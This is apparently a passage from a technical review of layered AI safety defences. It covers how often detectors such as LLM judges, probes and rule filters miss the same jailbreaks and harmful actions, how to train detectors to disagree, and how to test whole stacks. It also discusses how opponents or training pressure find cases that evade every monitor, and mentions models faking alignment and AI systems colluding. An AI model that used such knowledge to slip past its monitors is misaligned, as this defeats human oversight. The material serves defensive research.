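In Yang's study, the share of extra joint misses that difficulty accounted for depended heavily on how he measured difficulty. With referrals counted as catches, the share was 54% when he measured difficulty using the other two judges. It fell to 32% when he added the rule layer to that measure, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which cases are hard for judges.

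Difficulty can also result from shared causes, so the two are not separate explanations. If all four judges learned from similar text and therefore had the same blind spot, they would all miss the cases in it, and Yang's measure would classify those cases as difficult even though similar training caused the misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measure has a related problem. They had suspected that safeguards fail together because they all surround the same language model, but they measured difficulty by how that model behaves, so controlling for difficulty may remove part of the effect they were looking for.

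The correlation that remains after controlling for difficulty need not come from a shared mechanism. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, for example, some of it could come from the grading, because the same automated grader judged the answers for every safeguard. Yang tested one possible mechanism directly by checking whether disguised commands were especially likely to get past two judges at once. They were less likely to, but he had at most three such joint misses for any pair of judges.

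To find the cause, researchers would have to change one suspected factor and keep everything else the same, for example by putting identical safeguards around several versions of a language model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model isn't a clean test, because the baseline with no safeguard changed too. It fell from 0.62 on Vicuna to 0.30 on Llama-2, while the average φ among the six safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.285. In Yang's comparison, the rule layer uses no language model, people wrote its patterns by hand, and its developers had tuned it on some of the test cases. Any of these differences could explain why its misses overlapped so little with the judges' misses.

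## Building detectors that fail differently and using their disagreement

Yang's rule layer had very little in common with his language-model judges, and it mostly missed different cases. Developers often have to combine detectors that are much more alike, so it helps to know which differences matter most. The table lists six differences, ordered roughly by how much the detectors still have in common.

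| What differs | What the detectors still have in common |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Everything else |
| Training sample | The source of the data, the labelling rules, the architecture, the pretraining and the input |
| Architecture | The training data, the labels and the input |
| Pretraining data | The labelled examples and the input |
| Input channel (text, activations or logs of actions) | The labels, and often the underlying language model |
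| Type of mechanism (learned model or fixed rules) | The developers' idea of what to look for |

The order is only a guide, because changing one thing often changes another. For example, two language models with different architectures have usually also been trained on different text.

### Evidence on each kind of difference

The broadest comparison is an older study of image classifiers, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which examined 82 models. It paired a standard model (ResNet-50) with others that differed from it to varying degrees, and counted the photographs that exactly one model in each pair labelled correctly. The count was lowest when only the random seed differed. It rose with different settings (such as the learning rate), then with a different architecture, a different training objective and finally a different dataset. This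 comparison used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so the increase doesn't just reflect differences in accuracy.

ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the photographs. ALIGN, trained with a different objective on a different, much larger dataset, was right on 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, another model with its own dataset, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. The researchers suspect this is because CLIP's data was collected separately and in a very different way.

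Training each detector on a different sample from the same source seems to add little. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of networks, each trained on part of a dataset, was no more accurate than one network trained on all of it.

For probes, architecture can matter much more than the seed. When Kramár and colleagues chose the best of 100 seeds using validation data, the weighted error typically fell by 0.003. The best architecture beat the simplest by 0.039, about 13 times as much. These figures measure quality, not overlap, but the miss rates on separate test sets show that two architectures can also have quite different weaknesses:

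| Share of attacks missed | Attention probe | Early probe from an automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% |
| Conversations with several turns | 35.9% | 33.2% |

One probe is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. An automated search program designed the other. A stack of both would miss at most 7.8% of the attacks in long prompts and 2.4% of the jailbreaks. This pair is a favourable example, and the table doesn't show whether the two probes miss the same conversations in the last row.

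Results from AI companies suggest that probes and text-based detectors complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one made from Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of Haiku's size. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain harmful information, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the Haiku classifier also had less correlated scores than the two text classifiers did.

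The researchers tuned the weights in each average on the test set, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The correlation is between the detectors' scores on all the attempts, so it isn't φ. The probe also uses a different underlying model and a much simpler architecture than the text classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the input channel.

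Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit with Gemini. When their system referred the 8% of requests on which a probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either detector alone. Error rose again when the system referred more than the best share of requests, which suggests that the probe was right on some requests that the language model got wrong. But the error bars are wide, and most overlap.

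A detector that uses a new input channel isn't necessarily useful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports on a probe for the small model Gemma 3 4B. The probe was trained on one collection of forbidden questions and was 98.8% accurate on similar data, but only 7.5% accurate on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. As a second layer, it could stop at most 7.5% of the HarmBench requests, no matter how little its misses overlapped with the other layer's.

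Probes can also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar cases. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests about the same subjects. A probe on a Llama model, which kept its threshold from earlier, broader data, flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. It had apparently learned to detect risky subjects, which isn't enough to tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same material.

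### Choosing where detectors should disagree

Developers can train detectors to disagree, rather than hoping that different designs will produce different errors. The detectors should still agree on the training data, where the correct answers are known, so developers have to choose other cases for them to disagree on.

In *Different way classifiers can be diverse*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses ways to make classifiers differ, using the example of telling photographs of lions from those of huskies. One classifier might rely on the animal's colour, another on whether the ground is snow or dirt, and a third on the shape of the nose. Armstrong expects that training with different seeds would mostly produce colour classifiers. Requiring the networks to have different weights might not help either, since two networks with different weights can both classify by colour.

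Armstrong sees more promise in using another set of unlabelled images, such as photographs of many kinds of animals. Two classifiers would count as independent if they agreed on lions and huskies but one's answers on the new images did not help predict the other's. Ideally, the new set would contain every conceivable image, but he calls that intractable. Any practical method therefore depends on which unlabelled cases the developers choose.

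### DivDis step by step

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a training method called DivDis. It uses one neural network with several heads, which are separate final classifiers that share the rest of the network. The method has four steps:

1. Collect labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled cases from the setting where the classifier will work.
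2. Train every head to predict the labels of the training examples.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled cases.
4. Label a few of the unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Steps 2 and 3 happen together by minimising one quantity:

loss = Σ (errors of each head on labelled data) + λ₁ · Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ · Σ (difference between each head's mix of answers and the expected mix)

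The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each part counts. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and is zero when the answers are independent. The last part stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled case, which would also make its mutual information with the other heads zero.

The phishing detectors show why Lee and colleagues minimise mutual information instead of maximising disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled messages include equal numbers with only a link, only urgent wording, both, and neither.

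| Two heads | Messages on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to links | 0% | 1 bit |
| One responds to links, the other reverses its answers on the unlabelled messages | 100% | 1 bit |
| One responds to links, the other to urgent wording | 50% | 0 bits |

Maximising disagreement would favour the pair in the second row, even though both heads use only the links. Minimising mutual information would favour the pair in the last row, whose heads use different features.

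Lee and colleagues' main test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. They removed the mismatched photographs from the training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Then they measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method, with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
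|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better network from an ordinary ensemble hardly helped, presumably because both networks relied on the background. DivDis also scored over 75% on the images of a digit above a vehicle that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. Ordinary training did no better than chance on these images. With 4 labelled examples from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

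DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method, but that method needed group labels to choose its settings and fell to 40.6% without them. DivDis also depends on the unlabelled data containing the missing combinations. If every unlabelled waterbird were on water, the heads' predictions would not reveal whether they were using the bird or the background.

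DivDis keeps one head because the others may rely on shortcuts, but an operator building a stack might prefer to keep several. For example, discarding either the link head or the urgency head would lose coverage, though keeping both means accepting the false alarms of both, including one on every harmless newsletter with a link. Neither head catches the friendly note asking for bank details. A third head would help only if requests for bank details also predicted the label in the training data.

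### Training a second model to disagree with the first

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first network learns in the usual way. The second learns to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers from the first on unlabelled data. The researchers found that training both at once was unstable.

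If the two networks give a case alarm probabilities p₁ and p₂, D-BAT adds this penalty for agreement:

penalty = −ln( p₁(1−p₂) + (1−p₁)p₂ )

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks disagree if their answers are treated as independent. If both give 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.2. Pagliardini and colleagues consider a simple case with two equally predictive features and prove that if the first network uses only one, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features appear in different combinations.

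Their results also show how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. The last two columns give the accuracy of whichever of the two networks did better on validation data:

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Cancer images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

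D-BAT lost much, but not all, of its benefit in the vehicle test, where the images from elsewhere showed frogs, cats and other things that weren't cars or trucks. On pictures of everyday items, it made no clear difference to the accuracy of a single network.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If the data are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can learn to recognise them and reverse its answer only there. It then disagrees with the first network without having learned another useful feature. Two detectors trained this way could look very different in a test and still miss the same attacks among those that resemble the training data.

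Using ordinary traffic as the unlabelled data would cause another problem for a safety detector, because nearly all of it is harmless. D-BAT rewards opposite answers on every unlabelled case, so it would push the second detector to raise an alarm on almost everything the first one let through. DivDis is less risky because it rewards independent answers, and independent detectors can both raise alarms rarely. If each raises an alarm on 1% of requests, they disagree on only about 2%. Both papers test general image or text classifiers, so it is uncertain how well either method would work for a stack of safety detectors.

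Other methods make the networks respond to different changes in a case. Pagliardini and colleagues describe earlier work by Ross and colleagues that requires the networks' gradients to be at right angles. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. In the linear phishing example, the gradient is the pair of weights. A detector with weights of 1 for links and 0 for urgency has a gradient at right angles to that of a detector with weights of 0 and 1. Both fit the training messages, but they extrapolate differently because removing a link changes only the first detector's score.

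Damien Teney and colleagues applied a similar constraint to features from a pretrained network that stays fixed during training. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that no classifier built on this network can use a feature the network has already discarded. When Lee and colleagues tried their own version of Teney's method on the modified Waterbirds data, it scored 33.4% on the worst combination, no better than an ordinary ensemble. That test used only two classifiers, and Pagliardini and colleagues say Teney's method needs a much larger ensemble than D-BAT to overcome simplicity bias.

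### Different but useless

Detectors can be different simply because one of them is bad. Suppose a detector misses 10% of harmful requests, and an operator can add one of two others, each with a 1% false alarm rate. One is a trained detector, and the other raises alarms at random:

| Added detector | Its miss rate | Requests on which the two disagree | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10% | 10.8% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
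| Random | 99% | 89.2% | 0 | 9.9% |

The last three columns cover only harmful requests. The random detector is the more diverse choice as measured by disagreement and φ, but it stops almost none of the harmful requests that the original detector misses.

Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker found in 2003 that measures of diversity among an ensemble's members predict its accuracy poorly. Pagliardini and colleagues write that diversity still has no accepted definition. Researchers often define it by the members' errors, so increasing diversity can conflict with making each member more accurate.

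The conflict between individual accuracy and diversity can be small. *Amended Cross Entropy Cost* (2020) trains five small networks to read handwritten digits, with varying amounts of pressure to differ. With a moderate amount, the networks' average accuracy fell from 97.67% to 97.64%, while the ensemble's rose from 97.90% to 98.02%. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and the task is easy.

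A weaker model can be useful if it is good at something the stronger model isn't. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' study, adding ALIGN raised one stronger model's accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%, but another's only from 82.9% to 83.2%. Since the same model was added both times, the difference came from how well it complemented the other model. The useful measure of a new detector in a stack is how many target cases it catches that the others miss, at an acceptable false alarm rate.

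### Disagreement as a warning

Detectors that agree on familiar cases may disagree on novel ones, so an operator can use disagreement as a warning. Under the one-alarm rule, disagreement adds little for single cases, because the stack already stops any case that one detector flags. It is more useful when a system decides by majority vote, or when an operator wants to know whether a new kind of case has started to arrive.

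*When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) applied the idea to malware. It used PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files with a random forest, a collection of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the training data and chooses features from random subsets of the 202 available, such as the number of JavaScript objects in the file. Normally the forest classifies a file as malicious if more than half of the trees vote that way. Smutz and Stavrou added a third verdict, "uncertain", for files where the vote is too evenly split.

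They tested this on more than 100,000 documents from a real network and hundreds of malicious ones from two earlier studies of how to evade PDFrate. Those studies covered nine scenarios in which attackers either made malicious documents look harmless or hid malicious content in harmless documents. The trees largely agreed on nearly all the ordinary documents, while the detector rated most of the evasive ones as uncertain. In a second test, on more than 100,000 Android apps, a different detector also rated most novel attacks as uncertain.

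The method depended on giving the classifiers different information. When Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of support vector machines, another type of classifier, they found it crucial to give each one a random subset of the features. This fits the other evidence that giving classifiers different inputs helps more than giving them different training samples.

An uncertain verdict isn't the same as a catch, because somebody still has to examine the file or decide to block it. The nine scenarios came from studies published before this method, so their designers weren't trying to avoid a split vote. An attacker who knew about the uncertain verdict would have a reason to look for files that nearly all the trees classify as harmless.

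### Testing a batch for novelty

*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) describes the Detectron, a method that tests a whole batch of cases at once. It trains new classifiers to agree with an existing one on its training data but disagree with it on the batch. What the new classifiers learn from the training data should make it hard for them to disagree on a familiar batch, but it constrains them less on a novel one, so they can disagree more often.

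Some disagreement is possible even on familiar cases, so the test needs a baseline. In one experiment, Ginsberg started with a classifier for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs Shah and colleagues also used. He trained five new classifiers to disagree with it on 50 unseen photographs from the same source, and repeated this 100 times with different photographs and random seeds. He then chose a limit so that the number of disagreements stayed below it in 95% of these runs.

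He then repeated the procedure with batches of 50 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that resembles the original but is slightly harder for classifiers. The number of disagreements exceeded the limit in 83% of runs. This is a good result for 50 unlabelled photographs that differ only subtly from the training data.

The new classifiers must not train for too long, because a large network can eventually memorise the batch and disagree on all of it, whether or not it is novel. With batches of 100 photographs, the gap in disagreement between the familiar source and the new one was largest after about 50 training steps, then shrank as the classifiers learned to disagree on both.

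The limit also allows false warnings on 5% of familiar batches, so an operator who tested one batch an hour would get about one false warning a day. The Detectron is better suited to detecting a general change in traffic than a rare attack, because one novel attack among a thousand ordinary requests would barely affect the number of disagreements.

Developers can also train heads in advance to disagree, which avoids training new classifiers for every batch. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains pairs of heads to give independent answers on unlabelled data and treats cases where they disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images to create unfamiliar cases, and trains heads to label the clear images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. Whether these heads also disagree on other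 kinds of unfamiliar images depends on how similar those images are to blurred ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues found that training an ensemble's networks to disagree can make the ensemble less overconfident. They trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, then tested them on images that came from a different collection and belonged to none of the five. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five categories a probability above 90%. Ensembles trained to disagree, using a method called D-BAT, mostly stayed below 70%, and their accuracy on familiar images was only slightly lower (91.2% compared with 92%).

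### Estimating errors without labels

If training runs are well calibrated as a group, as described earlier, their disagreement can be used to estimate the error rate without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, showed that this works in practice by training the same network twice on the same data and comparing the two runs' answers on unlabelled test data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that disagreement tracked even small changes in the error rate when the researchers varied the training settings.

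If a detector's training runs are calibrated as a group, two random runs disagree, on average, as often as a single run is wrong. For example, if 30% of runs raise an alarm on a case, two random runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Calibration means that 30% of all such cases belong to the target class. A run misses a target case with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm on any other case with probability 0.3, so its error rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 42%. The same equality holds for any other percentage.

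The estimate fails when the runs make the same errors. Suppose half the messages in a new family are phishing, and no run flags any of them. The runs never disagree, so the estimated error rate is zero, but every run is wrong on half of the messages. The runs are no longer calibrated, because calibration would require none of these messages to be phishing.

In one real example, each of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT was right on at most 4% of passive sentences. Any two copies could therefore disagree on at most 8% of these sentences, so an error rate estimated from their disagreement would be 8% or less, when the true rate was at least 96%.

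Checking whether the condition holds requires the labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) makes this criticism and also reports that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. The estimate may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar data, where an operator would most want it. High disagreement is still informative, because two detectors that give opposite verdicts can't both be right, but low disagreement is harder to interpret.

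### How much agreement is worth

Suppose 10% of the requests of some novel kind are harmful. Each of two detectors misses 40% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. If neither detector raises an alarm, the probability that a request is harmful depends on how correlated their errors are:

| What the operator knows | Probability that the request is harmful |
|---|---|
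| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One detector raised no alarm | 4.7% |
| Neither did, errors independent | 2.1% |
| Neither did, φ = 0.4 for misses and for false alarms | 3.3% |
| Neither did, errors identical | 4.7% |

If the errors are identical, an operator who wrongly assumed independence would estimate the remaining risk at less than half its true value. The operator usually can't look up φ for a new kind of case, because measuring it takes labelled examples of that kind.

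Agreement between detectors means more if their developers have tried to make them disagree. If developers can't train new classifiers that fit the training data but disagree about a case, the verdict probably comes from the training data rather than from chance in training. The verdict can still be wrong, because forcing detectors to disagree doesn't correct errors in the labels, such as the forged bank messages marked as harmless.

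## Testing a layered defence as a whole

Detectors that agree can all be wrong, so measuring how much a stack lets through requires test cases with known labels. Every detector has to judge the same target cases, and the testers have to record every verdict, even after one detector has raised an alarm. A live system often stops at the first alarm, which saves money but leaves no record of what the later detectors would have decided.

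### What to record

Suppose three detectors judge the same 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones:

| Detector | Harmful requests it misses | Harmful requests only it catches | Harmless requests it stops | Harmless requests only it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 150 | 30 | 60 | 56 |

Together, the detectors miss 20 harmful requests and stop 128 harmless ones. The joint miss rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%.

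Detector C has the highest miss rate of the three but adds the most to the stack. Removing C would raise the number of missed requests from 20 to 50, while removing only A or only B would raise it to 25. A and B largely catch the same requests, so removing one has little effect while the other remains, but removing both would leave C alone, which misses 150. The small contributions are also uncertain, since the five extra catches from A are compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

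If some layers change the prompt or the model's behaviour, the whole stack also needs to be tested together, because separate verdicts can't show how the layers interact.

Small details of a test can distort the results. Yang did not show the judges the written descriptions that came with his test actions, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger. He also found that in 50 of 112 batches, a provider had served a different version of one judge from the one he requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in the record of each call. The affected batches were concentrated in one of his three collections, so a difference between versions could have been mistaken for a difference between kinds of case.

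Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. Yang's data included 379 harmless actions. A stack that raised no false alarms on any of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8% (at 95% confidence), eight times the 0.1% that Anthropic's researchers allowed for a detector in their tests.

### Referrals to a human

Some detectors can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. A referral stops a harmful action only if the action waits for a decision and the person then rejects it. If the action goes ahead while the referral is still in a queue, the stack has missed the action.

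The OpenAI judge in Yang's study referred 8.4% of the dangerous actions, so its miss rate depends on the share r of those referrals that a reviewer would stop:

miss rate = 9.8% − 8.4% · r

If the reviewer stops half of the referred actions, the miss rate is 5.6%. Yang had no data on reviewers, so he reported results for both extremes, r = 0 and r = 1. Changing how he counted referrals reversed five of his conclusions. Counting referrals as catches always favoured the judge that referred the most.

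Whether referrals count as catches or misses also affects how useful an additional layer looks. Yang added either the rule layer or a fourth judge to each of four sets of three judges. With referrals counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 additional cases across the four sets and the fourth judge caught 22. With referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21, so a developer who used only that count might reasonably have added a fourth judge instead.

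People are also imperfect reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that human oversight is often impractical because decisions happen too quickly, and that people tend to trust AI systems too much. Reviewers may also find the referred cases hard, since a detector usually refers what it can't decide. The operator can measure r by sending test cases through the ordinary review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop in time.

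### Sample sizes

Suppose a test produces no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of this result in n independently drawn cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, testers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

Each joint miss that does occur raises the number:

| Joint miss rate to rule out | Joint misses in the test | Target cases needed |
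|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 0 | 299 |
| 1% or more | 1 | 473 |
| 1% or more | 2 | 628 |
| 0.1% or more | 0 | 2,995 |

Testers have to set the number of test cases in advance, because adding cases until the result is good enough gives the defence several chances to pass.

A good stack can easily fail a small test. If the true joint miss rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, the stack has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a joint miss. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test needs nearly 2,000 cases and must allow up to 12 joint misses.

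Showing that two detectors' misses are nearly independent takes many cases. Two detectors that each miss 10% should jointly miss 1% if they are independent and 1.9% if φ is 0.1. A one-sided test at the 5% level that counts joint misses needs about 960 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That sample would contain about 10 joint misses on average under independence and 18 at φ = 0.1. The same test needs only about 120 cases to detect a φ of 0.4. A test that also uses each detector's own misses in the sample can detect a φ of 0.1 with somewhat fewer cases, roughly 730. A test of 120 cases that finds no significant correlation therefore can't rule out a φ of 0.1, which would nearly double the joint miss rate.

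Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that φ is undefined for a safeguard that never fails during the test, so this kind of analysis is least informative about the strongest defences. The limit on the joint miss rate can still be calculated, because it requires only the number of cases that got past every safeguard.

These figures assume that the cases are drawn independently. Three hundred requests made by rewording 30 originals ten times each may contain little more information than the 30 originals. If every version of an original gets the same verdict, a test with no joint misses rules out only joint miss rates above 9.5%, rather than above 1%.

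### Known cases and novel ones

The formula covers only cases from the same source as the test cases. Novel cases are scarce by definition, and a kind of case is no longer very novel once developers have collected enough examples to test on. The best available substitute is to hold whole kinds of known case out of training and test on those. A stack that catches all of 30 held-out kinds has passed 30 tests on novel kinds, however many examples each kind contains. This result applies to future kinds only if the known kinds are a fair sample of them.

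Test cases usually aren't representative of the cases that arrive, because people collect the ones they have noticed. In the earlier mixture, 10% of cases are hard, and each detector misses 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones. Suppose developers build their test set from cases that an older detector of the same kind caught. Of 1,000 cases, it would have caught 882 easy ones and 18 hard ones, so hard cases make up 2% of the test set. Two new detectors would jointly miss 1.4% of the test set but 6.8% of the cases that actually arrive. A larger test set collected in the same way would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 6.8%.

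### When the mix of cases changes

The mix can also change after the test. The table keeps both detectors exactly as they were and changes only the share of hard cases:

| Share of hard cases | One detector misses | Both miss | φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.8% | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 42% | 34% | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 74% | 61% | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 82% | 67% | 0 | 2 |

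When the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 90%, the joint miss rate rises from 6.8% to 61%, while φ falls from 0.64 to 0.30. When every case is hard, the misses are independent, but the stack still lets through two thirds of the cases. φ measures how much the cases differ in difficulty relative to the overall miss rate, so it falls when nearly all of them are hard. A correlation measured on ordinary cases therefore doesn't apply to an opponent who chooses hard ones, and a low φ is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low.

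Selection by a single detector is enough to change the mix this much, since 82% of the cases that get past one detector in the original mixture are hard. Training can have the same effect without any opponent. If developers reward a model for outputs that raise no alarm, training favours whatever the detector misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which monitoring became unreliable after developers used a monitor's scores to train the system it was monitoring.

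Keeping a second detector out of the training process gives limited protection if it comes from the same recipe as the first. Suppose the second detector originally missed 10% of cases. It misses 68% of the cases that got past the first detector, even though nothing was trained against it. If it came from a different method whose hard cases didn't overlap with the first detector's, it would miss only 3.6% of them.

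People who review AI systems' work face a similar selection effect. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI agents do safety research. They expect that if agents are trained for human approval, the mistakes that remain will mainly be the kinds human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Results for each type of attack

An operator can prepare for a change of mix by measuring detectors separately on each type of case. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, worked this out for intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for break-ins. They start from the covariance formula for two different methods, then divide the attacks into types. If type i makes up a share P_i of attacks, and detectors A and B miss shares A_i and B_i of that type, then:

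joint miss rate = Σ P_i · (A_i · B_i + covariance within type i)

The covariance within a type is zero if at least one of the detectors finds all attacks of that type equally hard. Finer types make this more plausible, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest including conditions such as heavy or light network traffic in the definition of a type. Where the covariance is unknown, the better detector's miss rate for each type still gives an upper limit:

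joint miss rate ≤ Σ P_i · (the smaller of A_i and B_i)

For example:

| Attack type | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent within the type | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

If the two types are equally common, A misses 27.5% of attacks overall and B misses 25%. Multiplying these rates gives 6.9%, but because the detectors have complementary strengths, the joint miss rate is only 3.5% if misses are independent within each type. Without that independence, it could be as high as 7.5%. If attackers switch entirely to type 2, the joint miss rate rises to 5% with independence. Even without independence, it can't exceed 10% for any mix of the two types.

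Against an opponent, the 10% limit is more useful than the average because it doesn't depend on which type of attack the opponent prefers. It holds only if the list of types is complete and the attacks within each type stay as hard as they were in the test. In the mixture of easy and hard cases, the same limit would be 82%, which shows that the stack has no good defence against hard cases.

Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of intrusion detectors often reported only averages. They also described "tailored diversity", in which designers make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Designers can do this only if they know which types of threat each layer misses.

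### Seven alignment techniques

For the methods that developers use to make AI systems safe in the first place, there are hardly any joint measurements. Dung and Mai therefore compared seven alignment techniques by judgement. From the research literature, they drew up seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety.
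- AI capabilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways.

They then considered each technique under each condition:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
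|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Uses an AI system's judgements instead | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 |
| AI debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
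| Representation engineering | Finds and alters concepts such as honesty in a model's activations | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | 2 |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has all of them except collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the three techniques' shared training process and reliance on feedback. These are also the cheap techniques, so combining them is easy but adds little protection against these failure modes. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary. The only failure mode they definitely share is dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. However, it is still unclear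 whether debate works in practice, and developers have strong commercial reasons to avoid Scientist AI because it would probably be less capable.

Dung and Mai's comparison rests on reasoned judgement rather than experiments, and they call it highly exploratory. They left out monitoring, so it doesn't cover detectors. Some of their verdicts are also inconsistent. For example, they warn in their discussion of iterated amplification that the systems may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as free of both.

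A yes-or-no verdict also can't give a joint failure rate. Suppose a condition arises with probability 10%, and three techniques fail only under that condition. If each then fails half the time, independently of the others, all three fail together with probability 1.25%. If each fails nine times in ten, the probability is 7.3%. The table would look the same in both cases. It is most useful for choosing which combinations to test first.

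### Intelligent opponents

One critic objected in an online discussion that correlation studies like Dung and Mai's are misleading when the opponent is intelligent, because such an opponent can make otherwise unrelated failures coincide. The objection holds for averages. For instance, Yang's φ near zero for rules and judges comes from a fixed list of actions that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

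Twenty years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had answered a related objection from security experts, who said that probabilities don't apply to attacks because attacks are deliberate. They replied that deliberateness concerns how a failure comes about and doesn't remove the uncertainty. Attackers don't fully know the system, and its owner doesn't know who will attack, when or how. Software engineers had once rejected probabilities on similar grounds, because a faulty program always fails on the same input, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive.

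Shared weaknesses also matter more when a defence faces an opponent. An opponent can make several layers fail on the same case only by finding one that gets past all of them. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a service running on several servers. Breaking into all of them takes several times the work of breaking into one if each has its own well-chosen password, but very little extra work if they all have the same defect. An operator who finds and removes a shared defect therefore makes the opponent's task harder, however skilled the opponent is.

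The objection does mean that testers should choose inputs for the whole stack and report results for the worst type of case as well as the average. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past every layer, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figure is 9.5%. Some developers already report results by number of attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts has been falling but is still relatively high.

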